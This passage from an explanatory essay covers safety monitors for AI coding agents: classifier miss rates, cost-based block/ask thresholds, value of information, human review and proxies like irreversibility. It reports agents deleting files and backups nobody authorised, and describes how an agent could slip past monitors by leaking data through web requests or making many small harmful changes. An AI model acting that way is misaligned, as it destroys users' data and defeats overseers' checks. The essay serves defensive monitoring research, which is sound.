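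Some of the classifier's errors occur because it lacks facts that neither the user nor the agent has written down. For example, `git reset --hard` can discard changes that the user hasn't saved to version control, but it may do no harm if there are none. The classifier now receives the status of the code before it evaluates a command like this. Before the agent sends code to a server, the classifier also receives information on whether the destination is public or private.

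Anthropic added facts of this kind after the AI safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with dangerous actions inserted into real coding transcripts. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's cases fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the cases the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to the added context, but it also introduced new rules for handling data, so the results don't show how much the facts alone helped. The cases were synthetic, and Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Anthropic didn't update the 17% figure in its August announcement.

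In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated that effect much better. They built 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project's own tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. Only the code inside the tool differs, so a monitor that reads just the request and the command can't tell the two apart, as with the thousand deletions.

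Their system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records which files changed, and gives a short report to a language model that approves or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, the software restores the earlier state. On one benchmark, replacing auto mode's classifier with this system cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a second benchmark, with more varied dangers, the share fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both checks used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures don't measure auto mode with Anthropic's own models. The first benchmark hides the deciding fact by design, so 62.7% isn't an estimate of everyday harm.

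The researchers then varied what their approving model could read:

| What the model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

More dialogue reduced harm partly by making the model block more of everything. Predictions of the command's effects reduced harm further but didn't help the model recognise the harmless twins. Only the observed effects both reduced harm and helped the model recognise the twins. The last row isn't a reason to discard the user's messages, because no user in these tasks wanted the file destroyed, so the model never had to judge whether the user had given permission.

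The extra information raised the average cost of a task on the second benchmark only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. But the method works only for effects that stay inside the isolated copy. Wu and colleagues disable the copy's network connection because nobody can take back a sent message. A command to delete a storage bucket at a cloud provider would therefore appear in the method's report as a failed attempt to connect, without any information about the bucket's contents.

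## Block, allow, ask or look: acting on an uncertain label

Claude Code's check gives a verdict, but for many deletions a monitor can correctly report only a probability. The signal introduced earlier (whether any program has read from the bucket in the past week) flags 68 of the thousand deletions. The flagged deletions have a 28% risk of catastrophe, and the other 932 have a 0.11% risk. To act on these probabilities, the company has to decide how much worse it is to lose live data than to stop a wanted deletion.

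### A price for each mistake

Let *p* be the probability that an action is catastrophic given the visible context, *L* the loss from a missed catastrophe, and *c* the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless action. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. The monitor should therefore block when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(*L* + *c*).

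This applies a general rule from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if it treats the less likely possibility as true. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. The formula also gives a value for τ, the highest acceptable risk in the earlier definition of catastrophic risk.

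If *L* = 100*c*, the threshold is about 1%, so the monitor should block the flagged deletions and allow the rest. If *L* = 1,000*c*, the threshold is just under 0.1%, and even the unflagged deletions are slightly too risky to allow.

| Rule | Catastrophes missed | Harmless deletions blocked | Cost if *L* = 100*c* | Cost if *L* = 1,000*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 20 | 0 | 2,000*c* | 20,000*c* |
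| Block flagged deletions | 1 | 49 | 149*c* | 1,049*c* |
| Block all | 0 | 980 | 980*c* | 980*c* |

The best rule changes when *L* reaches 931*c*, because the unflagged group contains 931 harmless deletions and one catastrophic one. This threshold depends on a single catastrophe, so it is imprecise. If the 932 deletions were a random sample from a larger stream, one catastrophe among them would be compatible with a true risk from about 0.003% to 0.6%, and blocking could become worthwhile at a loss anywhere from 170*c* to 37,000*c*.

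So as the loss grows, a smaller uncertainty about the risk can change the decision. If *L* is a billion times *c*, the monitor would have to distinguish a risk of one in two billion from one in 500 million, and no developer has the data to do that. If we take "a single occurrence is unacceptable" literally, *L* is infinite and the monitor must block every action whose risk isn't exactly zero. A company that wants its agent to do anything useful therefore has to accept some finite *L*, even for catastrophes.

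Even when nobody can estimate *p*, blocking at random helps little. The best choice of blocking probability limits the worst expected loss to *Lc*/(*L* + *c*). With *L* = 100*c*, that is 0.99*c*, compared with a worst case of *c* from always blocking. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for monitors that decide whether to restart a stalled agent.

### What one more fact is worth

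A monitor can sometimes look up a fact before it decides. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have had a measure of how much this helps, called the value of information. It is the expected loss from the best decision now, minus the average expected loss from the best decision after learning the fact. Looking is worthwhile if this difference is greater than the loss from looking.

A fact that settled the label would reduce the expected loss to zero, so no fact can be worth more than the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*c*. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) derives the same kind of expression for the loss from not seeing a hidden state, and points out that ambiguity causes no loss if resolving it wouldn't change the decision.

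The value of the signal about recent reads depends on *L*. At *L* = 100*c*, the best rule without the signal is to block everything, for a loss of 980*c*. The best rule with the signal reduces the loss to 149*c*, so the signal is worth 831*c*. At *L* = 1,000*c*, the signal is just as accurate but worth nothing, because the best rule is to block everything with or without it.

Suppose the monitor can also check whether a bucket's contents have a second copy. None of the 20 live buckets has one, but a company-wide job has copied 300 of the 980 scratch buckets, including 15 of the 49 flagged ones. If the check finds a copy, the monitor can safely allow the deletion.

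At *L* = 1,000*c*, the check lets the monitor allow 300 deletions it would otherwise have blocked, so it is worth 300*c*, or 0.3*c* per deletion. At *L* = 100*c*, the monitor already allows the unflagged deletions, and finding no copy wouldn't raise their risk enough to change that. The check then lets through only 15 more deletions, all of them flagged, so it is worth 15*c*, or about 0.22*c* per flagged deletion and nothing for the others. A developer should therefore run the check on every deletion in the first case (if it costs less than 0.3*c*) and only on flagged deletions in the second.

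The check has limited value because most scratch files have no backup either. "No copy exists" is true of all 20 catastrophic deletions and of 680 harmless ones. Looking inside the bucket as well would determine the label and save the whole 149*c* or 980*c*.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models do this calculation to decide when to ask a user a question. The model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, generates possible answers to a question, and estimates how much they would improve its final choice. It asks only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. Across four kinds of task, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing an illness, worth 10, a difference that a rule based only on confidence ignores.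 When the penalty for asking was small, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best rule that asked whenever the model's confidence was low.

The calculation is only as accurate as the model's initial probabilities. If a monitor assigns zero probability to a bucket being live, the calculation will show no benefit from checking. The method also evaluates one question at a time, so it can miss facts that are useful only together, like the two facts about the same bucket that the auditor had to check in the earlier example.

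### Asking a person

A monitor can also pass the decision to somebody else. Under Chow's rule, the classical treatment, a classifier should abstain when its most likely answer is too uncertain to justify the risk of a mistake. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule formally. With unequal losses, the monitor should ask when the loss from asking is smaller than both the expected loss from allowing the action, *pL*, and the expected loss from blocking it, (1 − *p*)*c*.

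Suppose each question adds a loss of a fifth of *c* and the person always answers correctly. At *L* = 100*c*, the monitor should ask whenever the risk is between 0.2% and 80%. It would ask about the 68 flagged deletions and allow the rest, which reduces the total loss from 149*c* to about 114*c*. At *L* = 1,000*c*, it should ask about all 1,000 deletions, for a total loss of 200*c* instead of 980*c*.

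But in Anthropic's comparison, testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so asking an inattentive person is much closer to allowing the action than to checking it. If a reviewer caught that share of catastrophic deletions and approved everything else, then at *L* = 100*c*, referring a flagged deletion to them would have an expected loss of about 24*c*, compared with 0.72*c* for blocking it.

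Asking more often can also make the answers worse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) scored a language-model guard on 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents, counting a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm. The best policy by this measure was to refer almost everything to a person. Turan then simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and gradually less so after that. With this reviewer, the best policy referred 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while referring every action let 57% through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it isn't evidence about real reviewers. However, Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

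A language model may not follow the cost rule even when it is given the probability. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple prediction would be. Each model then chose between acting on its own prediction and escalating to a human. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from about 53% to more than 100%, so some models usually escalated even when the prediction was almost certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold.

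When the prompt said that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, the right threshold was 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time without this information and 64% with it. When the model could also reason at length, it reached 79%. Training it on worked examples of the expected-cost calculation raised this to almost 100%, including on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. But without the stated accuracy, the trained model made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%. Supplying a reliable *p* is harder than teaching the arithmetic.

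A model's confidence is a poor substitute for that *p*. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when the confidence scores are estimates. Models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's comparisons. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues that when some variables are hidden, developers shouldn't treat a model's uncertainty as a measure of danger until they have tested it against labels of actual harm. For example, a monitor can be very sure that a command deletes a bucket without knowing what the bucket contains.

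### Learning from a mentor

If a monitor remembers the answers it gets, it might need to ask less often over time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when this is possible without a disaster along the way. At each step, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff μ at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe then, given that none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximise the product

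μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is the probability of getting through all *T* steps safely. Most learning theory adds payoffs up, so many good steps can make up for a terrible one. In a product they can't, because one payoff of zero makes the whole product zero. Small risks also compound, as they did over the 1,000 database upgrades.

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. As *T* grows, both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks should shrink to zero. The agent learns only from the mentor and never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar inputs, in the sense that if an action was right for one input, the extra risk of taking it for another is at most proportional to the distance between the two inputs.

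They prove that the goal is impossible in general, even with this assumption. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, the range is divided into many small sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section. The mentor knows every result, but advice about one section doesn't help in the others. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, but if there are also many more steps than sections, a catastrophe becomes nearly certain. In the worst case, then, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps will almost surely cause a catastrophe, though the mentor never would.

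The positive result needs the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that isn't too complex. Either the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are reasonably spread out, or it has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that works even if an adversary picks every input. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight. Now and then it asks the mentor at random and lowers the weight of policies that would have acted differently.
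2. At each step, it draws a policy according to the weights and finds the action that policy recommends.
3. If the mentor has recommended that action for a sufficiently similar input, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity test limits how much risk each mistake adds, so the total regret shrinks to zero.

The share of steps that prompt a question falls very slowly when inputs have many dimensions. With *n* dimensions, the number of questions over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is a question on 10% of a million steps when *n* is 1, and on 72% when *n* is 10.

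*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work, in environments where a wrong action can permanently rule out good options. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent again asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. The proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state, measures similarity perfectly, and knows which class the mentor's policy belongs to. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues, 2025) applies a simpler version of the idea to language-model agents and reports that letting them quit selectively makes them safer.

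The thousand deletions break the assumption that the agent sees the complete state. In the original model, the mentor's advice depends only on the input that the agent also sees. If that input is the bare command, the mentor has to give the same advice every time. If the mentor allows every deletion and each has a 2% risk of destroying live data, the chance of getting through all 1,000 safely is about two in a billion. An agent that copies this mentor has no regret, but is almost certain to destroy live data. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is trivial with such a mentor, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no reliably safe mentor exists. A mentor who blocks every deletion is reliably safe, but the agent then learns to block every deletion too.

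A mentor who can open the buckets gives better answers, but they don't carry over to other commands. Two commands that differ only in a random name may need opposite decisions, so the monitor has to ask every time. Asking can still be worthwhile, as in the calculation above, where it came to 200*c*, but the monitor doesn't learn to decide without the mentor.

Plaut and colleagues consider a similar problem with X-rays, where advice about a 3 millimetre spot wouldn't apply to a 3.1 millimetre spot if the risk of cancer jumped between those sizes. They reply that a good description of the two spots would treat them as dissimilar. That works when the image contains the evidence, but no description of a random bucket name can supply evidence that the name lacks. It is therefore more useful to ask this mentor where they found the answer. If they found it in an inventory of live buckets, the developer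 can add the inventory to the visible context.

### Replacing "catastrophic" with something visible

Developers often avoid estimating *p* by giving the monitor a proxy concept, as Anthropic does with its block rules. Common proxies are "irreversible", "outside the scope of the task" and "unrequested". A monitor can often apply these with limited context, because reversibility often depends on the tool and the user's request is usually in the transcript. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the share of reversible actions in a task as a property that developers can determine before the agent starts. The proxies also catch serious cases. A monitor that blocked actions that were both irreversible and unrequested would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion without any information about the volume's contents.

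*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that "outside scope" can be defined precisely enough to test. It counts an action as overeager if the user's request didn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads from a place on a list of sensitive locations. In one test, a user asks for help tidying a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four coding agents deleted the backup. When somebody relabelled 50 runs, the new labels agreed well with the originals (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

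However, the researchers had written down the intended scope in advance, which real users rarely do. Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired tests when the prompt explicitly stated what the user consented to, and in 17.1% when it didn't. So agents overstep more when the request is vague, which is also when a monitor has the least evidence of the intended scope. Scoring actions by what prompted them doesn't solve this problem. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested such scores on 24 matched pairs of authorised and unauthorised actions, and a threshold strict enough to remove the false alarms missed most of the unauthorised actions.

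It is also harder than it seems to tell whether an action is irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates 536 tools on a five-level scale. An action counts as fully restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. When one author reviewed 148 ratings with an AI's suggestions, only 75 matched. The sample over-represented the middle of the scale, so the mismatches don't give an error rate, but many were about facts that a tool's description leaves out, such as who can carry out the recovery.

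Later events can also make an action harder to undo. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased what a colleague had written since. Sometimes an action can't be reversed, only compensated for. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that rejects plans it scores as too hard to undo, and about a third of the 979 plans it admitted relied on compensation instead of reversal. Compensation may not repair all the harm, as when a customer is refunded for a wrong charge but has already missed a rent payment because of it.

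Even a perfectly learnable proxy can fail to indicate the fact that matters. The proxies "irreversible" and "unrequested" don't distinguish the 20 live buckets from the other 980, whether the user or the agent chose the 1,000.

Proxies work better as evidence for *p* than as verdicts. *NEXUS* (2026) combines features of a plan, such as irreversible steps, sensitive steps and deletions, into a calibrated risk score. When exactly one of its critical rules applies, it uses the score to choose between blocking the plan and asking the user. On synthetic test cases, this raised the share of correct responses by 27 percentage points.

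### Small steps and rescues

An agent can do great harm without taking any step that a proxy would catch. Suppose a user asks an agent to reduce storage costs. The agent shortens how long the company keeps backups from 90 days to 60, then to 30, then to 7. Each change serves the request, and anyone can change the setting back. But a nightly clean-up job deletes expired backups, and after the last change the company can't recover anything it lost more than a week ago.

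A leak can also consist of steps that are each permitted. Reading a customer file and opening a web page may both be part of an agent's job, but the agent can leak the file by putting its contents in the address of the page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs through a guard that records whether the agent has read any data. If it has, the guard treats any later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. The guard would have stopped for approval all 29 attacks in which the researchers could identify the harmful action, while a rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have stopped 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. All of the extra catches came from treating web visits as possible leaks, so the result supports treating web visits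 this way more than it supports giving guards memory in general.

*DreamGuard* (2026) blocks an action whose immediate risk is high, and holds one if its immediate risk combined with evidence from earlier steps passes a second threshold. This could catch the shrinking backups if each change looked slightly risky, but not if it estimated the risk of each change at zero. Small risk estimates can also add up over a long harmless run. If we simply combined 500 independent steps with a 0.1% risk each, the total would be 39%. DreamGuard sets its thresholds using safe runs to limit such false alarms, but a higher threshold also lets a patient agent take more slightly risky steps before it is stopped.

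The opposite failure is to block an action that looks destructive but prevents harm. Suppose an agent finds that a storage bucket of customers' medical records is open to the public, and proposes to delete the bucket. The deletion is irreversible and nobody asked for it. If the company has another copy, blocking the deletion saves no data and leaves the records exposed. Revoking a stolen password or shutting down an infected server can look just as alarming.

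Rescues like these break the assumption that a wrong block always does the same small harm *c*. Suppose one in every hundred harmless deletions is a rescue, and blocking it does 100*c* of harm. The average harm from a wrong block almost doubles, to 1.99*c*. At *L* = 1,000*c*, the total harm is now about 1,950*c* if the monitor blocks all the deletions and about 1,098*c* if it blocks only the flagged ones. About ten rescues in a thousand deletions are therefore enough to make blocking only the flagged ones the best rule again, as it was at *L* = 100*c*.

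Delaying a deletion by 48 hours would save most live databases, but here it would leave the medical records public in the meantime. The monitor could instead block the deletion and suggest closing public access to the bucket, which would stop the leak at once without destroying any data.
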